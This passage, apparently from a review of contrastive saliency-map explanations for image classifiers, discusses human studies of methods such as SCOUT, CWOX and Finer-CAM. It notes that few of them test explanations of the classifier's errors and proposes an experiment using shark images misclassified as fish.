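Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species that a network often confused. On randomly chosen pictures, people scored 77.4% after training with SCOUT, 76.7% with the swapping method and 80.5% with the researchers' own method, which matches body parts. SCOUT's 95% therefore seems to have depended partly on the birds or the set-up. On pictures selected because the researchers' method matched parts much better than the others did, people scored 82.1% with that method and under 65% with the others. This selection favours their method, but the result suggests that mismatched regions confuse learners. Every group saw contrastive explanations, so this experiment can't show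 whether people learn more from them than from ordinary heatmaps.

In tests with people, contrastive maps showed their clearest advantage in Xie and colleagues' study of CWOX, where students matched them to classes far more accurately than single-class maps. This shows that people can tell the two classes' maps apart, but not that they understand why the network made an error. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a benefit of contrastive over one-sided explanations, but it measures how well people make their own decisions, not how well they predict a model's errors. It varies the comparison class, which can be random, entered by the user or predicted to be the one the user has in mind.

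### Too few tests on errors

Much of the evidence for contrastive heatmaps comes from pictures the classifier got right. Williamson and colleagues tested CASE only on such pictures, and the main results for Finer-CAM combine right and wrong predictions. Elisha and colleagues treated the network's top class as correct, and Liu and colleagues chose pictures by the objects in them, regardless of whether CLIP had made a mistake. The teaching experiments focused on the students' own mistakes. The studies that showed people a network's errors, including *HIVE* and those with the foxes, mostly used single-class maps, and the results were poor.

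A method that explains correct predictions well may still fail to explain errors between similar classes. In these errors, the two classes often have close scores, and the cause may be another object in the picture or something missing from it.

A more relevant experiment could use pictures of sharks that a classifier had labelled "fish". One group would see no map, one the map for "fish", one the margin map and one an uninformative map. Everyone would see the same marked regions and say which, if painted out, would change the label to "shark". The researchers would paint out each region and run the classifier to find the right answers. In some pictures, none of the marked regions should change the label, so that participants who always expect the map to contain the cause would lose points.
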